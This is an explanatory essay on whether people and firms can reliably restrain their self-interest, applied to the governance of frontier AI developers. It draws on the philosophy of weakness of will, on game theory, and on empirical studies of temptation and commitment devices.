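# Whether people can reliably restrain their own self-interest, and what follows for governing powerful technologies

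## What would it mean for people to restrain themselves reliably?

Restraint means forgoing a gain one could take because taking it would harm oneself later or harm others. A dieter who refuses dessert shows restraint, and so does a company that delays a profitable product until it has been tested. Philosophers have discussed restraint since at least Plato, whose Socrates denied that anyone knowingly takes the worse of two courses. It is now a practical question for artificial intelligence (AI), because much of what limits the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, is their own promises.

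A pessimistic argument about such promises runs in five steps:

1. People often fail to restrain their self-interest, even when they mean to.
2. The companies that develop a technology, and the governments that oversee them, consist of people.
3. With a sufficiently powerful technology, even a rare failure can do severe harm.
4. Voluntary restraint therefore cannot keep such a technology safe.
5. Since people also write, enforce and obey rules, rules may not keep it safe either.

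Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came close to this argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called AI such a "glittering prize" that civilization will find it very hard to restrain at all (reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), which is a weaker claim than that restraint is impossible. Others accept only the earlier steps. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former board members of the AI company OpenAI, hold that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, but Business Insider reports that they also want third-party regulation, which would make little sense if step 5 were true. President Trump has expressed more confidence in the companies. In September 2026 he told reporters that he saw "tremendous self-policing" among them (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'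 AI development*).

### Three failures under one name

The word "fail" in step 1 covers at least three things, which have different causes and call for different remedies.

One is weakness of will, or a self-control problem: a person acts against what they themselves judge best, usually for an immediate reward. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out. An agent acts in this way if they do something intentionally, believe that an alternative is open to them, and judge that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. Take a man who lives alone and resolves on Monday to go running on Tuesday. On Tuesday he feels tired and stays on the couch, still thinking that he ought to run. He has wronged nobody and broken no promise to anyone else. (Present bias, the extra weight people give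 to rewards available now, is a common explanation.)

Even someone with perfect self-control can face a conflict between private and common interest. Suppose that each household beside a lake can dump its garbage in the water or carry it to a less convenient landfill. One can of garbage makes no perceptible difference to the lake, so a disciplined resident may dump hers every week without ever acting against her own judgement of what serves her. If all her neighbours reason the same way, the lake becomes foul for everyone. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not holding back, but all are worse off if nobody holds back.

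The remaining failure is being unable to make a promise that others can believe. Game Theory 101's *Commitment Problems*, a lecture in an online course, calls this a commitment problem. Players can commit only to moves they will be willing to carry out when the time comes, and the lack of a credible promise may leave both sides worse off. In the lecture's example, a police officer asks a driver for consent to search the car. A quick look would save them both time, but nothing holds the officer to a quick look once the trunk is open, so the driver refuses. This can happen even if the officer isn't weak-willed, because he may be following his own best judgement both when he makes the offer and when he goes back on it. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, meaning that it is best for the planner when announced but no longer best when it must be carried out. An honest officer who really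 would stop after two minutes faces the same refusal if he has no way to show it.

Evidence about one of these failures therefore does not settle the others. An experiment on snacking is weak evidence about whether two rival firms can trust each other, and a firm that keeps every internal deadline may still pollute. A single act can also combine these failures. The philosopher J. L. Austin described a diner at a college table who takes two segments of an ice cream cut into one segment per person. He does it calmly, perhaps against his own principles, and somebody else presumably goes without.

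Philosophers disagree about what counts as weakness of will, and their answers affect how we judge a broken pledge. On Davidson's definition, someone who changes their mind and then acts on the new judgement is not weak-willed. Richard Holton argues instead that weakness of will is the unreasonable abandonment of a resolution, an intention formed to withstand an expected temptation. On his account, "we reconsidered" is not a sufficient defence if the reconsideration was prompted by the pressure the resolution was meant to withstand. Alison McIntyre goes further and thinks that a person who gives in is typically more rational if they admit they should not than if they also talk themselves out of that judgement.

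One reasonable objection to drawing these lines so firmly is that some theorists model weakness of will as a social dilemma inside one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a version by Gregory Kavka in which a hungry shopper has a health-conscious side that wants a granola bar and a taste-conscious side that wants gelato. Both would accept sherbet over nothing, but if each insists on its first choice, the shopper buys nothing. This conflict has the same structure as a social dilemma between people, but the circumstances differ because the sides of one person meet again every day and cannot leave, whereas rival firms may meet once over a decision that nobody can reverse.

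Kavka's picture may fit organisations better than it fits shoppers. *The Problem of Platform Self-control*, a book chapter that draws on Facebook's record, argues that a company can have a self-control problem that none of its employees has. The chapter attributes Facebook's reluctance to act on right-wing misinformation to fear of retaliation by powerful politicians, the temptation of short-term profit and some internal conflict. But a company can also restrain itself better than its employees would alone, because it can require two signatures or give a safety team a veto. Step 2 is true, but it does not by itself show that institutions share the failings of individuals.

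### Two games

Conflicts between private and common interest come in two main forms, which look alike to an outside observer. In both tables below, two rival laboratories, A and B, decide separately whether to hold back a risky product or go ahead with it. The numbers are payoffs, with A's first, and higher is better.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
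| **A goes ahead** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so each laboratory does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. Two self-interested laboratories will therefore both go ahead and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

Trust does not help here, because if A were completely certain that B would hold back, A would have the best possible reason to go ahead, a payoff of 5. Changing the payoffs does help. A penalty of more than 2 for going ahead would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 3, for example, going ahead yields 2 instead of 5 against a restrained rival and −2 instead of 1 against an unrestrained one. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect without any outside authority,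 since each side can punish the other later.

**Assurance game**

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A goes ahead** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the reward for going ahead alone has changed, from 5 to 2. Each laboratory now prefers to hold back if, and only if, the other does. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Once both laboratories hold back, neither gains by going ahead, so no penalty is necessary. But both going ahead is also stable, because a laboratory that holds back alone gets 0. Each laboratory therefore needs confidence that the other will hold back. Verification, the means of checking that others are keeping an agreement, can provide it.

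How confident A must be that B will hold back depends on the payoffs. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q to A and going ahead is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should hold back when q exceeds one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harsher example, in which joint restraint pays 4, going ahead always pays 3 and holding back alone pays 0, so A needs more than 75% confidence. The required confidence also rises with the number of parties when a single defector can spoil the result. If each of ten laboratories wants better than even odds that all nine others will hold back, it must be about 93% confident in each of them. With a hundred laboratories, the figure is about 99.3%.

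A laboratory that says "we would slow down if the others did" is in effect claiming to be in an assurance game. Outsiders can't easily test this claim, because a laboratory in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by saying it.

### Why "reliably" depends on the stakes

For many purposes, people restrain themselves well enough. If 99 residents out of 100 use the landfill, the lake stays nearly clean. If a task needs ten volunteers and twenty come forward, it can still be done if half of them drop out. But some goods require everyone to restrain themselves. A single leak can thwart an investigation, for example, and step 3 of the pessimistic argument claims that powerful technologies belong in this category.

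The arithmetic is short. Suppose that each of n actors holds back with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is p multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − pⁿ. With p = 0.99:

| Number of actors | Chance that all hold back | Chance of at least one lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% |

To bring the risk for a hundred actors down to 1%, each would have to lapse no more than about once in ten thousand opportunities. Because n includes repeated opportunities as well as actors, ten companies that each face one serious temptation a year reach n = 100 in a decade. The value of 0.99 is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why an ordinary standard of good behaviour may not be enough where one lapse is ruinous. It also shows that reducing the number of actors able to cause the harm can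 lower the risk as much as improving their character.

The philosopher Philip Pettit points out that stakes can also rise because, in some dilemmas, a lone defector leaves those who held back worse off than if nobody had. His example is disarmament, where a single holdout can subjugate everyone who gave up their weapons, even if 99 out of 100 did so.

However, actors' lapses are often not independent, and assuming that they are can overstate or understate the risk. When actors respond to the same pressures, such as the same investors or the same election, their lapses cluster. If all hundred actors always behaved alike, the chance of any lapse would fall from 63% to 1%, but every actor would lapse at once. Lapses can also spread. Live Science's opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another: if one pushes ahead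 recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take that as permission. If each firm is 0.99 reliable while all the others are still holding back, the chance of a first lapse is the same as in the table, but the damage after it is greater.

The problem can arise even when nobody is selfish. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a hazardous discovery, and all of them care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is optimal, because judgements vary and only the most optimistic person needs to favour it.

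*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that well-informed altruists would not simply act on their own impressions. My decision to publish a discovery changes the outcome only if nobody else publishes it, so I should ask what it would mean if everyone else had looked at it and declined. Usually it would mean that I am too optimistic. This argument is sound for people who share a goal and reason carefully about one another. It is less reassuring about competitors, who may want different outcomes and may see a rival's silence as an opportunity.

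### Where restraint comes from

If people do hold back, the cause matters, because some sources of restraint withstand pressure better than others and each addresses only some of the failures.

Evidence reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that managing temptation over time, with help from one's surroundings, may work better than using will to resist it in the moment, which is what most people mean by self-control. People who seem highly self-controlled may owe much of their success to habit, which keeps temptations from arising. But will and habit chiefly address weakness of will. A habit of careful testing may restrain a company for years, but neither will nor habit changes what a rival stands to gain by going ahead.

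People can restrain themselves more reliably by making arrangements in advance. A commitment device removes a later option or penalizes it, as when a saver locks money in an account until retirement. The same device can make a promise believable to others. In lecture notes on threats and promises, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) lists three ways to gain credibility: reduce one's own freedom of action, change one's future payoffs, or manipulate risk. Any such arrangement is weak if the person it binds can cancel it without penalty, because it then restrains them no more than a resolution would.

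Peers can encourage restraint through pressure and reassurance. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute to a common good to the extent that others do. Seeing others restrain themselves gives them a reason to do the same, but they tend to stop when others stop. An industry or profession may turn peer pressure into self-regulation by writing rules and applying them to itself.

The accord that prompted Trump's remark about self-policing belongs mostly here. It is a voluntary public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, although Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier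 AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard of self-regulation. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An external auditor could give rivals in an assurance game the confidence they lack, but in a prisoner's dilemma an auditor's report would change what a company does only if it harmed the company in some way.

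Formal rules, meaning requirements set by law or treaty and applied by a named body, can impose that penalty. How well they deter depends on the size of the penalty and how reliably it is enforced. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty just over 2 is enough if every violator is penalized. If inspectors catch half of them, the penalty must exceed 4, and if they catch one in ten, it must exceed 20. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, can reduce the odds of a penalty further, and a company that expects never to be penalized has the same incentives as in the original table.

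## How often do people resist temptations they want to resist?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates denies that anyone knowingly takes the worse course. This implies that no one stays on the couch while thinking that he ought to run, and that a man who seems to do so must have misjudged what was best. Aristotle accepted that such failures happen. In a passage cited in the encyclopedia's entry *Weakness of the Will*, he says that the self-controlled person masters temptations that defeat most people, while the akratic (weak-willed) person gives in to temptations that most people master. Donald Davidson's essay "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970) tried to explain how someone can act against his own judgement without contradicting himself. The man on the couch judges that running is better in the light of all the reasons he has considered,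 but he also judges unconditionally, or "all-out", that staying put is better, and he acts on that second judgement. The two judgements do not contradict each other, because only the first is relative to a set of reasons. Holding both is still irrational, because it breaks what Davidson called the principle of continence, that one should do what all one's available reasons together favour. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum notes that many philosophers reject this account, and that some think people can act even against an all-out judgement.

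### How a plan reverses itself

Economists and psychologists have mostly studied the same failure through how people value delayed rewards. In the standard economic model, called exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with every week of delay. A reward of size A that arrives in t weeks is worth A × δᵗ today, where δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a low δ is impatient, but consistently so. Choosing between 100 in a given week and 120 a week later always means comparing 100 with 120 × δ, however far away the two weeks are.

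The psychologist George Ainslie argued that people instead discount along a hyperbola, so that a reward of size A delayed by t weeks is worth A ÷ (1 + kt). A larger k means more impatience. Value falls steeply at first and then levels off. With k = 0.25, delaying a reward from today to next week reduces its value by a fifth, but delaying it from the fourth week to the fifth reduces its value by only a ninth.

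In 1997 the economist David Laibson applied a simpler formula with much the same effect. An immediate reward counts in full, and a reward of A in t weeks is worth β × δᵗ × A, where δ (delta) is the discount for each week of waiting and β (beta) is a single extra discount on any reward that is not immediate. Take a man with β = 0.7 and δ = 1, who favours immediate rewards but does not mind how long he waits for later ones. If he can have 100 now or 120 next week, he values the 120 at 84 and takes the 100. If he considers the same choice a month ahead, β applies to both rewards, so he values the 120 at 84 and the 100 at only 70, and he plans to wait. When the day comes, the 100 is immediate and counts in full, so he takes it.

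| Discounting | 100 now | 120 in 1 week | 100 in 4 weeks | 120 in 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.8 | **100** | 96 | **41.0** | 39.3 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 100 | **108** | 65.6 | **70.9** |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | **100** | 96 | 50 | **53.3** |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.7, δ = 1 | **100** | 84 | 70 | **84** |

Bold marks the preferred reward in each pair. Neither exponential discounter reverses a plan, but the other two do. How often a present-biased person reverses a plan depends on how small β is and how much larger the later reward is. With δ = 1, the man would wait for the 120 if his β were above 0.83. At β = 0.9 he would wait for the 120 but abandon a plan to wait a week for 105.

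These formulas describe a change of ranking, which is not quite what Davidson meant. When the man takes the 100, he may sincerely think it is the better choice. His conduct fits Richard Holton's account better, because he has abandoned a resolution under the pressure it was meant to withstand.

To measure β, many experimenters use the convex time budget. Participants divide a sum between an earlier and a later date, and whatever they leave for the later date grows. They are present-biased if they take more at the earlier date when that date is today than when it is some weeks away. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates from 28 articles. They found that people are present-biased on average, but that estimates vary widely between studies. They also found modest selective reporting, so the published results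 somewhat exaggerate the bias.

Part of the variation depends on whether participants chose between sums of money or something else, although this difference weakened when Imai and colleagues corrected for selective reporting. Several careful experiments had found little or no present bias for money. *How Soon is Now?*, a paper on the same method, suggests one reason. Experimenters had often delayed even the earliest payment slightly to make early and late payments equally convenient, so participants never chose between money now and money later. Imai and colleagues found that the length of this delay affected measured present bias across their wider collection. Present bias therefore looks real but uneven, and the β of 0.7 above is an illustration, not an estimate for a typical person.

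### A week of desires

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) recorded people's desires as they occurred in ordinary life, where temptation usually arises unexpectedly and concerns food, sleep or a phone. Choices between payments cannot show how often people give in to such temptations. The researchers lent handheld devices to 208 people in and around Würzburg, Germany, and obtained usable data from 205. Nearly three quarters were university students, and the average age was 25. Seven times a day for a week, at random moments, a signal prompted participants to report any desire they had then or had had in the last half hour. They rated its strength and how far it conflicted with their own goals, and recorded whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it, even in part.

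The participants reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, sleep or drink. Slightly more than half did not conflict with any goal, and 9% conflicted strongly. Participants tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on about 70% of the desires they did not resist and 17% of those they did. At first sight, then, people who try to resist a desire succeed about five times in six.

Some of those successes were not due to effort. Participants also left 30% of their unresisted desires unsatisfied, presumably because they had no opportunity, and some of the resisted desires would have gone unsatisfied for the same reason. A desire that someone resisted at three o'clock and satisfied at four could also count as a success. However, the researchers set a strict standard for failure, counting even eating part of a chocolate bar as giving in. Not every failure was weakness of will in Davidson's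 sense, because a person who stops resisting a nap may have decided that the nap was the better choice. All of these results depend on what participants chose to report.

The average participant reported about 38 desires in the week, tried to resist 16 of them and gave in to roughly three of those. That success rate, about five in six, is good enough for a diet but far too low for anything that must never fail. If each attempt were independent of the others, someone with this record would get through about one week in twenty without a lapse. The signals covered only part of the waking day, so the true number of lapses was probably higher.

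The data give little support to the idea that people resist temptation more successfully when more is at stake. Participants were more likely to try to resist a desire that clashed badly with their goals, but once they tried, the degree of conflict made no difference to whether they held out. They gave in more often when the desire was stronger, to about 11% of the weakest desires they resisted and 26% of the strongest. These were everyday goals, though, and nobody in the study stood to lose a career or cause a disaster by giving in.

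After heavy drinking, participants acted on 55% of the desires they resisted, close to the 66% they acted on when they did not resist. They gave in to 26% of resisted desires when alone and 18% in company. But when the other people were already doing the tempting thing, participants tried to resist only 28% of their desires, compared with 38% otherwise. These are correlations, and people do not choose their company at random, but Hofmann and colleagues allowed for differences in personality and in the kind of desire.

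The kind of desire also made some difference. In Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist in Everyday Life*, participants resisted 44% of desires to eat and gave in to 22% of the ones they resisted. They resisted 61% of desires to sleep and gave in to 15% of those. Opportunity may explain part of the gap, since a student in a lecture can get to a snack more easily than a bed.

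### The marshmallow test and ego depletion

Larger studies have found little support for two famous ideas in psychology about who gives in to temptation and when. One is that a capacity for restraint appears in early childhood and shapes the rest of life. The other is that willpower runs down with use.

In the marshmallow test, an experimenter leaves a small child alone with a treat and promises a bigger reward, such as a second marshmallow, if the child can wait. Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Philip Peake reported in 1990 that preschoolers who waited longer had higher achievement and better social and emotional behaviour as adolescents. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) re-examined this link in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, focusing on children whose mothers had not completed college. Each extra minute a child waited at age 4 was associated with achievement about a tenth of a standard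 deviation higher at age 15. That correlation was half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by a further two thirds when the researchers controlled for other differences between the children. Links with behaviour at 15 were much weaker and rarely statistically significant.

Neuroscience News' *Is the marshmallow test still valid?* describes a reply in which Armin Falk, Fabian Kosse and colleagues argue that the new data confirm the original finding, because the children who waited still did significantly better on a test of attainment ten years later. The disagreement is largely about the controls. If clever children also happen to be patient, a fair test should remove the effect of cleverness. But if patience helps children to learn, controlling for what they have learned removes part of the effect the test is meant to measure.

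Longer follow-ups have found even weaker links between waiting time and later outcomes. Sperber and colleagues (2024) compared how long 702 children waited at age four and a half with how they were doing at 26. Waiting time had a correlation of 0.17 with educational attainment and −0.17 with body mass index, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation in each. Almost every association lost statistical significance after adjustment. UCLA Anderson Review's *New Study Disavows Marshmallow Test's Predictive Powers* describes another study, by a team that included Mischel, which followed the original children into their 40s. Waiting time did not predict any of about a dozen outcomes, including net worth, diet and smoking.

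These results are evidence against using one test at age four to predict which adults will restrain themselves, but they don't show that self-control is unimportant. Watts and colleagues cite research by Terrie Moffitt and Avshalom Caspi in which a broader measure of self-control, averaged over early and middle childhood, predicted how people fared in many areas of adult life.

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control is a limited resource, so people who have just exerted it should be worse at exerting it again. Roy Baumeister and colleagues made the idea famous in 1998. In their best-known experiment, hungry students who had to eat radishes and leave fresh chocolate cookies alone gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. If the theory were right, restraint would be least reliable when temptations come one after another.

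In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), Hagger and colleagues had many laboratories follow the same procedure and a preset analysis plan. The combined effect was close to zero. Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs objected to the task. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* reports that they said they had approved it under time pressure and never regarded it as a definitive test. They promised a multi-site study of their own, with procedures that really involved self-regulation.

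Vohs later led a larger test with Schmeichel and colleagues, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021). It combined results from 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, each of which used one of two procedures. The difference between people who had just exerted self-control and people who had not was 0.06 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of around 0.3, the size the researchers had hypothesized. Some evidence still points to a small effect, however. When Vohs and colleagues included the participants whom their plan had excluded, the difference rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant, and the data then fitted both hypotheses about equally well. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), which used a different pair of tasks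 with 1,775 people in 12 laboratories, found a significant difference of 0.10.

An effect of 0.10 is very small. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had just exerted self-control would do worse about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Exerting self-control in the laboratory therefore seems to reduce people's self-control very little. These experiments cannot show what months of pressure or lack of sleep would do. In the study by Vohs and colleagues, the effect was larger among participants who reported more fatigue.

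### Why some people struggle less

Participants in the Würzburg study also answered a standard questionnaire on self-control. People who scored high on it reported as many desires as everyone else, but their desires were weaker and conflicted less with their goals. They also resisted less often, about 35% of the time compared with 42% for low scorers, and were no more successful when they did resist.

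To check whether high scorers had the same temptations and merely described them more calmly, Hofmann and colleagues asked 69 outsiders to rate how problematic each kind of desire is for the average person. By those ratings, high scorers did have slightly less problematic desires (a correlation of −0.20).

Habit is one likely reason. A woman who runs every Tuesday out of habit doesn't have to talk herself into going. *More than Resisting Temptation* (Galla and Duckworth, 2015) tested this idea in six studies with 2,274 people. One study followed teenagers who attended a five-day meditation retreat. Those with better self-control beforehand had stronger meditation habits three months later, and these habits statistically accounted for their greater success in keeping up the practice. In another, study habits helped explain why students with better self-control completed more homework, earned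 higher grades and were more likely to persist through the first year of college. Because the researchers did not assign habits, something else, such as enjoying the work, could have produced both the habit and the success.

Some specialists have since changed their minds about willpower. In *The Self-Control Industrial Complex*, which he calls a confession, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht (2025) admits that he helped promote the idea that success depends on mustering willpower in the moment.

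Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Beyond Resistance*, reanalysing four datasets on daily life with 32,049 reports from 559 people. People with high self-control again reported milder conflicts between their desires and their goals. They did not act significantly less on desires that conflicted with a goal, but they did act more on desires that conflicted with none. The evidence for this selective indulgence is weaker than the evidence for milder conflicts. It came mainly from two datasets that the researchers had already explored, and in the two they kept for replication the association was smaller and not significant.

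If a person's good record comes mostly from routine and familiar surroundings, it is weak evidence that they can be relied on to resist a strong temptation of a new kind, for which they have no routine. Nobody in these studies faced such a temptation, so this is an inference from ordinary life. Wenzel and colleagues also warn against extending their results to addiction or dieting, and their participants were mostly young and female.

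It is also unclear how people with good self-control come to have milder conflicts. Wenzel and colleagues measured how strong the conflicts were, not what people had done to prevent them, and earlier experiments on whether such people deliberately choose less tempting surroundings gave mixed results. If they do, others can copy them, for instance by leaving the phone in another room or adopting a commitment device. But they may instead care more about meaningful or productive activity than about immediate pleasure, and others would find that preference much harder to copy.

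## Do people keep to limits they set for themselves in advance?

People who expect to give in to a temptation can act beforehand to make giving in impossible or attach a penalty to it. The usual example is Ulysses in Homer's *Odyssey*, who wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, and survive. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made the story a standard model of self-restraint in his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Elster considers Ulysses not fully rational, because a fully rational man would not need to be tied up, but able to reach the same end indirectly. The economist Thomas Schelling opened his essay *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) with the same episode.

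Ulysses succeeds because he knows in advance that he will want to steer towards the singing. Schelling's definition of the problem includes this foresight. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, he describes a person who knows he will later choose differently from how he would choose now if he could make the decision final. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, Schelling (1978) compares such a person to two people fighting for control, one who wants clean lungs and one who adores tobacco. The smoker needs to win only occasionally to spoil the other's plan.

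In another essay, *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, Schelling lists tactics for people trying to resist temptations such as smoking or drinking. Some remove the temptation, such as keeping no liquor in the house. Others make it harder to reach, such as throwing one's car keys into the darkness, or put the person under surveillance. A drinker can also give the keys to a friend, who might be talked into returning them but can also recognise an emergency. Ulysses's crew could not be talked round, because they could hear neither the Sirens' song nor his pleas. A drinker who keeps his own keys has no such protection, and neither does a company that can rewrite its own safety policy or a legislature that can easily amend its constitution.

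### Foreseeing the lapse

Economists, following Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, call people sophisticated if they foresee their own present bias and naive if they do not. The man with a β of 0.7, for example, plans to wait for 120 but takes 100 when the day comes, because he then values the 120 at only 84. Suppose he can set a penalty in advance, which he must pay at once if he takes the 100. To make him wait, the penalty must exceed 16, so that taking the 100 leaves him with less than 84. The penalty he chooses depends on how well he foresees his present bias.

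| β he expects to have on the day | Value he expects to put on the 120 | Penalty he chooses | What he does, with a true β of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 84 | 17 | Waits and gets 120 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 5 | Takes 100, pays 5 and keeps 95 |
| 1 (no bias) | 120 | None | Takes 100 |

The man who partly understands himself ends up with the least, because his penalty costs him money without changing what he does. A wholly naive man sees no reason to buy a commitment device. A sophisticated man would pay up to 14 for one a month ahead, because he then values the two rewards at 84 and 70. Delaying the penalty weakens it. If he had to pay a week after taking the 100, the penalty would have to exceed about 23 to deter him, because he would discount it as heavily as he discounts the later reward.

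### Savers, smokers and typists

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether ordinary savers would choose to restrict access to their own money. They worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao and randomly divided 1,777 current and former clients into three groups. The bank offered one group an account that barred withdrawals until the client reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. A marketing group received a similar visit encouraging them to save but was not offered the account, and a control group received neither. The restricted account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction brought clients no financial gain. Even so, 202 of the 710 clients offered the account (28%) opened one.

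After a year, average savings in the group offered the locked account, including people who had turned it down, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group. This difference was about 80% of the group's earlier average savings, although the estimate was imprecise. The average gain over the marketing group was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A few large savers can distort an average, so the share of clients who increased their savings at all gave a clearer result. That share was 10 percentage points higher in the group offered the locked account than in the control group, and 6 points higher than in the marketing group.

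Half of the locked accounts never received anything beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos. The lock prevented withdrawals but did not require further deposits, and only two of the 202 clients chose automatic transfers. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that some clients were sophisticated enough to open the account but not to keep using it.

Some clients may also have wanted protection from their families. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* summarises a later finding that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on durable goods used mainly by women, such as sewing machines, when the bank offered them the account. If a woman doubts her husband's restraint, the lock may resolve a conflict of interest between them, even if her own self-control is strong.

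Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank on a harder problem. Smokers could deposit their own money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, the bank returned the money without interest, and if they failed or missed the test, it gave the money to charity. Of 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. In a surprise test at twelve months, when no deposits were at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, of whom only about 9 to 15% passed. (Karlan was president of a company that offered commitment contracts online and Zinman was on its advisory board, as their paper discloses.)

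Even the smallest of these estimates implies about 27 extra passes among the 781 smokers. Only 21 of the 83 who signed passed the later test, so the contract cannot account for the whole estimated effect. Giné and colleagues raise the possibility that the offer itself prompted some smokers to try to quit without signing. Chance may also have made the estimate too high.

Most of the smokers who signed still failed, 54 out of 83 at six months. But a smoker of 14 cigarettes a day has to forgo about 2,500 of them to quit for six months, so this record is not as poor as it looks next to that of the Würzburg participants, who held out against about five in six of the desires they resisted. The contract also stopped restraining people once it ended. One woman worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, and she told interviewers that fear of losing her savings had helped her refuse.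 She later relapsed to about 20 a day.

Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, studied data-entry workers at an Indian firm for 13 months (102 workers, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*). The workers normally earned a fixed rate for each field they entered accurately. On randomly chosen days, they could set themselves a target, and if they missed it they earned half the rate for all their output. Meeting the target earned them nothing extra, so a worker with perfect self-control had no reason to set one. Workers nevertheless set a target 36% of the time. Setting one raised their output by an estimated 6%, about as much as an 18% increase in the rate of pay.

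There is good evidence that these workers were managing a self-control problem. The researchers randomly assigned workers to different weekly paydays, and output was 8% higher on payday than at the start of the pay week. Without present bias, workers would have to discount the future by 4% a day to explain this difference. Those whose output rose more than average towards payday were 49% more likely to set targets. Many workers tried targets early on, and this link grew stronger as they gained experience.

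### Savers who paid their own penalties

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) let low-income savers in the Philippines design their own contracts by choosing a savings goal, a schedule of weekly deposits and the penalty for default. The trial had 913 participants, and if a client fell three deposits behind, the account closed and the penalty was due (World Bank blog post by John, then publishing as Hofmann). The offer greatly increased average bank savings, but 55% of the clients who opened an account defaulted and lost money.

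John suggests that the savers who defaulted may have set their penalties too low to overcome their self-control problems, like the man in the table who chose 5 when he needed 17. The smokers' deposits fit this explanation. Those who failed had put an average of 277 pesos at risk by the sixth month, compared with 1,080 for those who passed. But neither result proves that a larger penalty would have worked. A smoker who has already started again has good reason to stop making deposits, and a saver may default because she has lost her income.

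People who accept commitment contracts may not want to be bound at all. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered contracts for gym attendance in an experiment with 1,248 people. Contracts to go more often significantly increased exercise, and many participants accepted them. But about half of those participants also accepted a contract to go less often. Someone who skips the gym out of weakness might want a penalty for staying away, but it is hard to see why they would also want one for going.

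Carrera and colleagues attribute part of the demand for the contracts to mistaken beliefs and to noise in how people valued them. Acceptance had little connection with measured present bias. Demand fell when participants received information that made them more aware of their own time inconsistency, but it should have risen if the contracts had appealed mainly to people who knew their own weakness. Some participants had probably signed because they were confident of meeting the target anyway, and lost interest when that confidence fell. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts left participants worse off on balance, and that a plain subsidy for each visit would have produced the same extra exercise more efficiently.

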